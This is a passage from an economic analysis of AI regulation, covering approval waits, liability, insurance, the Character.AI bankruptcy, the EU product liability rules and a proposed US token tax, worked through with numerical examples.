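Downstream developers could also lose money. Under the bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, an order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the suspended model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This closes the distillation loophole in the state laws, but a company that sells medical software built on the suspended model would have nothing to sell until it adapted another model. The bill's provisions on orders include no compensation for such a company. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act in concert with them, so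 an unrelated company that had already downloaded an open-weight model might be free to keep using it.

The two bills also differ in what happens during a dispute. A developer suspended under the FRONTIER Act could ask for a hearing, but the model would stay off the market until the Secretary ruled, which could take up to 30 days. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would presumably stay on sale until the judge ruled, so the public would bear the risk of a long case. Anthropic has its own reason to prefer a judge. When it published its framework in June, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

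Neither bill would let the government block a model that helped criminals commit a hundred separate $20 million frauds, because no single incident would be large enough. Banks and their customers would bear those losses. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticizes the FRONTIER Act because it would require developers to report incidents that harmed nobody but let officials act only on very large ones.

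### What a 75-day wait costs

A fee moves money from a developer to the government, which can spend it on testing. When a release is delayed, most of the value the developer loses goes to no one else. A delay also affects customers immediately because they have to wait for the product, whereas a fixed fee gives the developer no reason to raise its price. A legislature can waive a small company's fee, but it can't restore the time the company loses waiting for approval.

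Suppose a developer has finished a model that 10 million people would subscribe to at $40 a month. Computing costs $10 a month per subscriber, so the developer would make $30 a month on each. The model is worth $60 a month to each subscriber, who would gain $20 a month. A rival charges $30 a month for an older model that has the same computing cost and is worth $45 a month to these people. If the developer has to wait 75 days (2.5 months) for approval, 6 million of them subscribe to the older model in the meantime and 4 million go without.

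The developer loses $1 billion in revenue and saves $250 million on computing, so its profit falls by $750 million. The 6 million people who settle for the older model lose $5 a month each, and the other 4 million lose $20 a month, which comes to $275 million over the delay. The rival makes an extra $300 million. These losses exceed the rival's gain by $725 million, and the government collects none of it.

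The result changes if the rival has to wait too. Suppose the rival is four months from finishing an equally good model, and that once both are on sale, the companies split the subscribers equally and competition lowers the price to $34. If only the first developer has to wait 75 days, its lead shrinks from four months to six weeks. If the rival's new model has to wait 75 days as well, the first developer still gets its full four months, but they start 75 days later.

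| | Only the first developer waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | −$750 million | −$300 million |
| Rival | +$300 million | No change |
| Customers | −$275 million | −$425 million |
| Total | −$725 million | −$725 million |

The total is the same in both cases, but a wait that applies to everyone shifts much of the burden from the first developer to customers, who also wait longer for the price cut. The rival still makes $300 million from its older model, but loses the same amount because its new model is late. The example assumes that the wait doesn't affect later models.

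These losses must be weighed against any accidents that testing prevents. Leaving aside deaths and injuries, a wait that costs $725 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 7.25 percentage points. For a $1 billion disaster, the threshold in both bills, it would have to lower the chance by 72.5 points. A blanket wait is therefore hard to justify unless the possible disasters are much larger than $1 billion or testing is very good at finding the dangers.

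### A speed limit on AI research

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a different kind of wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposed federal law has five principles, including mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.

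This wait would not postpone the sale of the new model, only the arrival of its successor. The delay depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it made research s times as fast, the work done in a 75-day wait could have been finished in 75/s days, so the company falls behind by

75 × (1 − 1/s) days.

The company loses 25 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and 56 days if it makes research four times as fast. The company would therefore lose the most time when AI is doing most of the research, which is also when Amodei fears that developers could lose control of the process.

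Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei recommended for the law. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of investor pressure on laboratories. The example above suggests another reason, since a company that waits alone loses far more than one whose rivals must also wait. If a model speeds up research by half, Anthropic would lose less than five days of progress by waiting 14 days.

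An American speed limit would not bind foreign developers unless their own governments adopted one. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, two 25-day delays would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead each year. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China, which would put part of the cost of protecting the lead on American chip companies and their Chinese customers.

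### China's filing system

China already has something close to approval before release. Its generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. They require companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt.

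China calls its approval process for generative AI "filing", but officials test the product and can reject it. A 2024 technical standard called for companies to check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, with at least 96% acceptable, and to check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions. At two minutes each, these checks would take about 170 hours, or a month of one person's work. Waiting for a decision usually costs far more, and the generative AI rules set no deadline for one. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that it had failed its first attempt without learning exactly why, and that the whole process took months.

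Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, five and a half months later. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu opened theirs on the same day. Baidu had been the first large Chinese company to show a chatbot, but batch approval took away much of its head start. In the 75-day example, the first developer kept its four-month lead because both companies waited equally long. If officials had approved both models on the same day, it would have had no lead.

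The system has not kept new companies out. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. Small companies also have an easier route, since an application that connects to an approved model can register more simply with the local office, as 105 did in 2024. This lowers the cost for downstream developers but gives them a strong reason to buy from a developer that already has approval. These counts leave out companies that gave up or never applied.

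Foreign companies do much worse. A senior official told the Financial Times in November 2024 that they would face a long and difficult process without a Chinese partner. Apple turned to Alibaba for the Chinese version of its AI features, and Samsung used Baidu's technology in phones it sold in China. The partner can charge for its model and the approval it holds, so part of what the rules cost foreign companies goes to Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access from China, so the rules are not the only barrier.

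Much of the Chinese assessment concerns political content, so the system is poor evidence on whether approval prevents catastrophes. It does show that a government can screen hundreds of AI services and that companies will wait months for access to a large market.

### Drug companies pay to wait less

American drug companies have needed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for decades. According to Amodei's June essay, a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Most of this time is spent on clinical trials, which produce evidence about the drug, and the final review usually takes about a year or less.

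In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged $4.68 million to review a drug application that included clinical data, and half as much for one that did not. A company with fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, can have the fee waived for its first application. Even the full fee is small next to the cost of delay, since a drug with $500 million in yearly sales earns that much in about three and a half days.

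Companies had good reason to accept these fees when Congress introduced them in 1992, because the money paid for more reviewers and came with review deadlines. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office (2002). *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews were worth $7 billion to $11 billion to producers and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers. If these estimates are right, slow reviews had cost patients at least as much as they cost drug companies.

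Review deadlines can also move costs back to patients. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. Reviewers may have been rushing, but the drugs decided at the last minute may also have been harder cases.

A fee-funded AI regulator could offer developers a similar bargain. The developer in the example loses $10 million in profit for each day it waits alone, enough to employ 25 reviewers for a year at $400,000 each. Speed matters even more for AI than for drugs because models become outdated sooner. A one-year review takes up about 8% of the roughly 13 years that a new drug typically sells without generic competition, while a 75-day review takes up about 40% of the life of a model that newer ones replace after six months.

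### Would the leading laboratories gain?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their benefit, which economists now call regulatory capture. Four companies that each stand to gain $100 million will lobby harder than 100 million customers who each stand to lose $4. Stigler listed control over the entry of new rivals, which licensing provides, among the main favors an industry wants from government.

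Drug regulation offers some evidence on who bears these costs. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) found that FDA rules badly damaged the research productivity of small American drug companies, while large companies gained more from weaker competition than they lost in their own research. Incumbents can benefit even if they haven't captured the regulator. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) showed in a formal model that the first companies in a market can expect faster approval than later ones, even from an honest agency.

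David Sacks again objects that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs more easily than small firms, and he calls Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. He also says the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

According to Parekh's summary, the plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. If so, a business that adapts a small model would have no duties under it, and Sacks's objection would fail. As with the dispute over 10^25 FLOP, his objection would be much stronger if the final law dropped the exemption. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

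Exempting small firms does not rule out capture, because the leaders might want protection from large challengers. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. In the example, a leader loses $750 million if it waits alone and $300 million if everyone waits, so it has reason to prefer that everyone wait. But it would make more money with no wait. A purely selfish leader would support the rule only if it expected to lose its lead soon, or if the rule kept some rivals out altogether.

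Who bears the burden of waiting depends largely on which models trigger the wait. If a company had to wait only when its model was better than anyone else's, the leader would bear most of the burden and its rivals could catch up. If every company had to wait whenever it improved on its own last model, their ranking would stay roughly the same.

Anthropic's defenders can also point to costs it has already accepted. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and began moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. These steps are better evidence of sincerity than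 an essay, but Anthropic can reverse them whenever it likes. Investors did not seem to mind the news. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on it, though one morning's price could reflect many things.

Safety advocates complain of the opposite, that Anthropic asks for too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. According to Stanciuc, advocates had criticized the October draft for its weak blocking power, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry".

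Their complaint weakens the theory that Anthropic wants strict rules to crush its competitors, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to make models so difficult to block. Anthropic could still be engaged in capture in Stigler's broader sense, because a large company can also gain from a weak federal law that replaces stricter state ones. The company would then benefit from a law that leaves other people exposed to accidents.

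In September, Sacks said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Releases would not have to wait for approval, and developers would pay only after someone had been harmed.

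## Liability: developers, insurers and uncompensated victims

What a developer pays under product liability depends on the legal standard and on whether it has the money.

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires, usually the care a reasonable company would have taken. Suppose a system that checks a chatbot's medical advice costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. A court would probably consider it unreasonable not to use the system, since it prevents $3 million of expected harm a year. A developer that installs it spends $1 million a year and owes nothing after an accident, so the victims bear the remaining $2 million a year of expected harm.

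Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. It would still install the system, because doing so would cut its expected yearly cost from $5 million to $3 million. Patients are equally safe under both rules, but strict liability shifts $2 million a year in costs from the victims to the developer.

### Prices, premiums and indemnities

If the danger grows with use and the developer has a million subscribers, strict liability adds $2 a year to the cost of serving each one, so the subscription price will probably rise. Under negligence, the developer pays only for the checking system. That cost is mostly fixed, so the owners probably bear it, and the subscription price doesn't include the remaining danger.

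Insurance turns a rare, large loss into a regular bill. An insurer might charge $3 million to cover $2 million of expected damages, with the extra $1 million paying for staff, brokers and the capital it holds in case of a bad year. If the premium rises with sales, the developer will tend to pass it on to customers, while a flat premium acts like a fixed cost.

Companies also shift liability through indemnities, which are promises to pay for legal claims against someone else. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. Customers get much less protection for accidents, because standard contracts commonly limit what the supplier owes them to about a year's fees and often make them indemnify the supplier for claims about their own products.

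Suppose a medical software company pays $200,000 a year for a model, and an error by the model injures a patient who wins $5 million from the company. If the supplier's liability is limited to one year's fees, the company can recover at most $200,000 from the supplier.

The contract does not bind the patient, who could try suing the supplier instead. If the supplier lost, it could demand the $5 million from the software company under the indemnity, but the software company has only $1 million, so the supplier would bear the other $4 million. If the court found only the software company liable, the patient would bear that $4 million.

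### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how companies behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. For example, a firm with $50 million in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm creates $10 million of expected harm a year. Because it can pay at most $50 million, it expects to pay only $0.5 million a year. Victims, their insurers and the public bear the other $9.5 million.

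A rival with more than $1 billion in assets and the same risk expects to pay the full $10 million. The small firm therefore has a cost advantage of $9.5 million a year, whereas the usual complaint is that regulation favors large companies. It can charge less because strangers bear most of its accident costs. It might even launch a product that earns $3 million a year and causes $10 million of expected harm.

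The small firm also has less reason to be careful. The table assumes that a $2 million precaution would halve the risk and that a court would find a firm negligent for not taking it.

| Firm's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Left to others | Buys it under strict liability? | Buys it under negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $9.5 million | No | No |
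| $300 million | $3 million | $7 million | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $0 | Yes | Yes |

The firm with $300 million behaves differently under the two rules because, under negligence, taking the precaution frees it from liability altogether. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves its expected payment, saving $1.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) showed that the comparison between the rules also depends on whether care requires money or only effort. Money spent on care is no longer available to pay victims, which makes care slightly cheaper for a firm that expects to lose everything in an accident.

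The calculation may exaggerate how careless AI start-ups will be. A start-up with $50 million in the bank may have a market value of $1 billion because investors expect large profits later. Its owners would lose that $1 billion if an accident destroyed the company, so they have good reason to prevent one. But victims could collect only what the company's assets fetched after the accident, when few investors would still expect large profits.

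Large companies can be judgment-proof too. A company with $10 billion in assets could not pay for a $100 billion disaster. It could also try to protect those assets by putting a risky product in a subsidiary that owns very little.

### What compulsory insurance would change

A government could require the small firm to show that its insurance and assets together would cover $1 billion of harm. Shavell (2005) analyzes this kind of rule in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. If the insurer charged only the expected cost of claims, the firm would buy about $960 million of cover for $9.6 million a year. It would still have a 1% chance of losing its remaining $40 million, so its total expected cost would be $10 million, equal to the expected harm it creates. Victims would also be fully compensated.

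The effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can check that the firm has taken the $2 million precaution. If it can, it can cut the premium by about $4.8 million for a firm that takes the precaution, and the firm will take it. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and being careful saves the firm only $0.2 million in expected losses, compared with $0.25 million without insurance. Compulsory insurance would then slightly weaken the firm's incentive to be careful, because paying the premium leaves it with less to lose.

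An AI insurer can probably confirm that a filter is running, but it will have more trouble learning whether managers listen to their safety staff. Outside audits like those Illinois requires could help.

A yearly premium of $9.6 million would use up almost a fifth of the firm's assets and might drive it out of business. This would be a good result if the product were worth less than the harm it caused. Shavell argues that firms able to borrow against future profits will not be wrongly excluded, but a young AI company may struggle to convince a lender. The insurer doesn't know the true risk either. If it thinks the yearly chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 5%, the fair premium could be anywhere from about $1 million to $48 million.

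The case for compulsory insurance is stronger when accidents hurt people other than the product's customers. Customers who understand a product's dangers can refuse to buy it or demand a lower price. A patient whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack has no such choice, and a child using a chatbot may not understand the danger.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for accidents they never priced. Some have responded with exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that rules out claims connected with almost any use of AI, for use in policies that cover company directors and professional errors.

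If the medical software company had an ordinary $5 million policy, it could pay the injured patient in full. If the policy had an AI exclusion, the company could pay only the $1 million it owns. The exclusion lowers the insurer's costs, and perhaps the premium, at the patient's expense.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard, which help it judge how much care its customers take. Such policies mostly suit businesses that use AI or sell products built on it, whose possible losses are far below $1 billion.

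The largest developers have more trouble finding enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than a third of the minimum property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic had also considered setting aside investors' money for claims, which would leave their shareholders to bear the losses.

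### Character.AI

Character.AI ran an app on which people, many of them children, talked to fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. The companies reached settlements in January 2026 on confidential terms. According to Open Class Actions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, the settlements created no fund for other victims, and the wider litigation kept growing.

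Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports. But the company would have been in trouble even without lawsuits, so a developer can become judgment-proof for reasons that have little to do with its accidents. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's account of the court papers, puts the company's computing costs at $56.1 million for the first eight months of the year. That is about $7 million a month, and its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

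Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. It entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The winning bid for the platform is worth more than $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a license and certain legal claims, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The platform bid includes $24.7 million in cash (The News International, 2026, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business*), so the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. A Delaware court was due to consider them on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

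It is unclear how much of this injured users will get, because the early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not address how the court will treat their lawsuits. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral and the costs of the case normally come first. Injured users then share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, although any liability insurance the company bought could increase what the users receive.

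Suppose lenders and lawyers take $12.7 million of the cash, leaving $32 million. Injured users have valid claims for $20 million, and other creditors are owed $60 million. Both groups receive 40 cents on the dollar, so the injured users get $8 million and the other $12 million of their claims goes unpaid.

The terms of the sale also affect this split. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer's contract, signed before the auction, required a court finding that the buyer has no liability for users' earlier conversations (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). If the buyer in the example had to take over the injury claims, it would bid $20 million less, leaving the other creditors only $12 million. The injured users could collect their full $20 million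 from the buyer, if it had the money. Selling the assets free of claims therefore shifts $12 million in the example from injured users to the company's other creditors.

Some injured users may not make a claim. Character.ai argued that it did not have to notify current and past users individually and planned to inform them through its blog and app (Rijo, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, 2026). Someone who has stopped using the app could miss the deadline to file a claim. The company also asked for permission to pay up to $2.5 million to suppliers it could not replace. Those suppliers can threaten to cut off the service, so they have a better chance of full payment than injured teenagers do.

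Users could also lose privacy if a bankrupt chatbot company sells their chats. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale of chat histories from more than 21 million accounts, at least 2.1 million of which belong to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The company has since said it will not transfer minors' accounts and data. Selling the adults' chats probably raises the sale price and so the amount creditors receive.

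People with new claims may have better prospects against Google, because a bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits only against the bankrupt company. To win, they would have to show that Google was legally responsible for the app. Shavell considers, as one remedy, extending liability to richer parties who can control the company that causes the harm.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive applies strict liability to defective products that come onto the market after that date, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless.

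Proving a defect in an AI model is hard for someone who can't inspect it. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules should raise the number of successful claims, and therefore insurance premiums.

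The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to seek compensation under another law. A company can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defense. Where the defense is available, victims could bear the cost of the most unexpected AI failures.

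An injured patient can sue the medical software company, and also the model's developer if the model itself was defective. Each can be liable for the full damages. If damages are €5 million and the software company has only €1 million, the model developer may have to pay the other €4 million. No contract between the companies can reduce the patient's rights.

The directive lets a company that builds a small firm's software into its product agree in advance not to recover damages from that firm. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects and cannot recover the cost from the supplier.

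When the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the maker's authorized representative in the EU. If neither exists, liability can pass to a fulfillment company that stores and ships the product. A distributor or online marketplace may be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month.

These rules shift the risk that a foreign maker is out of reach from the victim to the maker's European partners. A representative that earns €50,000 a year could face a €5 million claim, so it will want insurance or a much higher fee. The chain of liability works less well for a model that people download directly from a foreign website, because it may have no importer and nobody ships it. EU countries may set up compensation funds for victims who find no solvent company to sue, but the directive does not require them to.

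### American bills that point in opposite directions

In the United States, state tort law still governs most AI injury cases. Two Senate bills would change this, but both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an American agent who can receive lawsuits. This would make it easier to start a case against a foreign company, but collecting the money could still be impossible if the company has no American assets. (California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the state sue over severe harms from the largest models.)

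The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from many lawsuits over tools that professionals such as doctors or lawyers use to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models. If a doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis, the patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice. The cost would fall on the doctor's insurer and eventually on other doctors through their premiums. If the doctor had acted reasonably, the patient might recover nothing.

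### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify that AI developers meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. The certifying bodies would compete on cost and technical standards, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

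Once the protection applies, victims can still sue the person who misused the model. But criminals are often impossible to find, and those the police catch have often spent the money. If a gang uses a certified model to steal $20 million from pensioners and has no money left to repay them, the pensioners and their banks bear the whole loss. If the gang reached the model through another company's app, the victims might sue that company, unless the protection covered the company too.

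The pensioners might not have won against the developer anyway, since courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. Certification would leave victims better off only if it prevented a larger share of their losses than they could otherwise expect to recover from developers. If they could expect to recover 10%, for example, it would have to prevent more than 10%. Developers would also save on lawyers and insurance, and competition might lead them to pass some of these savings on to customers.

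The result depends heavily on the certification standard, because a protected developer has less financial reason to do more than the standard requires. Ball wants competition between certifiers so that they can try different approaches. But developers that choose their own certifier have a reason to pick a lenient one, just as they do when they choose an auditor.

The proposal would probably attract mainly large developers. The firm with $50 million in assets expects to pay only $0.5 million a year in damages, so it would not spend $1 million on certification to avoid them. A firm with the same risk and enough money to pay its victims could save up to $10 million. Certification would then remove liability from the companies best able to compensate victims. Legislators could reduce this problem by making certified developers contribute to a fund for victims of misuse, but this would make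 certification less attractive.

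## A tax on AI usage: the token tax bill in Congress

A developer pays a usage tax on everything it sells, including the vast majority of answers that harm nobody, whereas under liability it pays only after something has gone wrong. On 6 August 2026, three House Democrats (Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs) introduced a detailed design for such a tax, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044.

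The bill would raise money to pay for jobs, because its sponsors expect AI to cause mass unemployment. It is not a safety law, but a government that wanted to tax the dangers of AI would face the same choices about what to measure, whom to charge and how to stop companies from avoiding the tax.

### How companies charge for AI

AI models read and write text in tokens, and developers usually charge business customers per million tokens. Tokens that the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. Suppose a developer charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. A program that summarizes a doctor's notes might read 3,000 tokens and write 500, which would cost 1.1 cents.

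Most consumers pay a flat monthly fee or nothing. Of two subscribers who each pay $20 a month, one might use $3 worth of tokens at business prices and the other $60 worth. A tax on revenue would be the same for both, but a tax on tokens would be 20 times as high for the second.

### What the bill would tax

According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, the tax would apply to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. Each year a company would pay the larger of

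2% × the market value of the tokens it processes

3% × its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates.

A company that sells $10 of tokens at the market price would owe 20 cents under the 2% tax on the tokens' value and 30 cents under the 3% tax on revenue, and it would pay the larger amount, 30 cents. The 2% tax is the larger one only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue, which can happen if it has many free users. If a chatbot company earned $1 billion while its users consumed $2 billion worth of tokens, the tax would be $40 million on the tokens and $30 million on the revenue, so it would pay $40 million.

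The rule on affiliates matters because some developers also sell applications. Suppose two rival coding assistants each use $4 million worth of tokens a year. One buys them from an unrelated developer, which adds 3% to the bill to cover the tax. The other belongs to a developer and gets its tokens free. If the tax ignored dealings between affiliates, the second would have an extra cost advantage of $120,000 a year. Taxing those dealings removes that advantage but requires officials to value the free tokens.

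The 2% and 3% rates would apply while unemployment was at or below 5%. Above that level, both would rise with unemployment, whatever its cause. The bill uses the official U-4 measure, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. In April 2020 the pandemic pushed the ordinary unemployment rate to almost 15%. A similar shock would raise taxes on AI companies and their customers during a recession that AI had not caused, though the Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

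### Who would pay the 20 cents

The table applies the bill's 2% rate to $10 of tokens. The last column shows the effect on a downstream developer that spends 40% of its revenue on tokens. The figures ignore the small additional tax on the price increase itself.

| Pass-through | Customer pays | Model developer keeps, after tax | Added cost for downstream developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10.10 | $9.90 | 0.4% of revenue |
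| 100% | $10.20 | $10.00 | 0.8% of revenue |
| 150% | $10.30 | $10.10 | 1.2% of revenue |

At the 3% rate, which would apply to most ordinary sales, every change is half as large again.

The model developer earns more on each sale at 150% pass-through, but its total profit still falls. A monopolist passes through 150% of a tax when, for example, its customers' demand has a constant elasticity of 3. The 3% price increase then cuts its sales by about 8% and its profit by about 6%.

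Suppose a medical software company has $1 million in revenue, spends $400,000 on tokens and makes a profit of $100,000. A 3% tax that its supplier passes on in full costs it $12,000, or 12% of its profit. If its competitors also use taxed models, it can probably recover most of this by charging hospitals more. If its competitors use fewer tokens or run their own models, it will have to absorb more of the tax.

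The company would pay much more if fine-tuning the model made the company itself subject to the tax. If all of its revenue came from AI services, it would owe another $30,000, for a total of $42,000. The sponsors probably don't intend this, since *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes the bill as a tax on large AI companies.

### What would determine pass-through

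Nobody has measured how much of an AI usage tax developers pass on to customers. All the large developers would face the tax, so competition would tend to push the share passed on toward 100%, unless their data centres were full.

The length of contracts affects how soon customers pay for the tax. If 60% of a developer's sales are at prices fixed for the year, and it passes on the full tax for the rest, pass-through is 40% in the first year. It rises to 100% as the contracts come up for renewal. Many commercial contracts let the seller add new taxes to the bill, which would remove this delay.

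Customers who can switch to an open-weight model have more bargaining power. Suppose switching requires $200,000 of engineering work and the new model costs the same to run, apart from the tax. The medical software company would not switch to save $12,000 a year. But a bank that spends $20 million a year on tokens would save $600,000 a year and recover the $200,000 in four months. Developers may therefore absorb the tax for their largest customers and pass it on in full to the small ones.

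Some customers might tolerate a much higher tax. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay 10%. This is weak evidence, since a company can support a tax in public and still look for a cheaper supplier once it has to pay.

Falling prices would make the tax's effect hard to see. If competition would have cut the price of some tokens from $10 to $6, the price might fall only to $6.12 with a 2% tax. Customers would be paying the whole tax even though their bills went down. To measure pass-through, economists would need a comparison, such as the prices the same developers charge in countries without the tax.

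### Taxing where the customer is

The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the objection that a tax on providers would subsidize foreign ones, because American businesses would buy from them to avoid the tax. This is a serious problem if the tax depends on where the provider or its computers are.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes collecting the tax at the point of sale instead. If a customer in Greece uses an American model that runs on computers in Ireland, Greece collects the tax. The developer can't avoid the tax by moving its computers, and countries without AI companies of their own still get some revenue. Foreign and domestic providers face the same tax, so it gives customers no reason to prefer either.

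A small country might still find such a tax costly. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, most of which came from American companies. They suggest that countries act together, which would make retaliation harder.

Their tax would also exempt small AI companies and sales from one business to another. Korinek (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, likewise distinguishes between AI services that people consume and AI that businesses use to produce other things. An article quoted on TaxProf Blog gives the example of taxing someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it to plan an advertising campaign. The reasoning is that taxing business inputs does more than taxing profits to discourage companies from using the most efficient methods.

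H.R. 10044 would tax both consumer and business use. Under a consumer-only tax, neither the medical software company nor a hospital that bought its software would pay more. The burden would fall on people who use AI in their private lives and on the companies that serve them. But a freelance designer who used one subscription for both client work and personal writing would have an incentive to call it all a business expense to avoid the tax.

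### Can the government count tokens?

Casar argued in an op-ed for The American Prospect that companies already track token use to bill their customers. But Irwin and colleagues warn that a developer could report fewer tokens to the tax authority than it processed. It could split the same text into tokens differently, claim to have used a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden tokens a model writes while reasoning.

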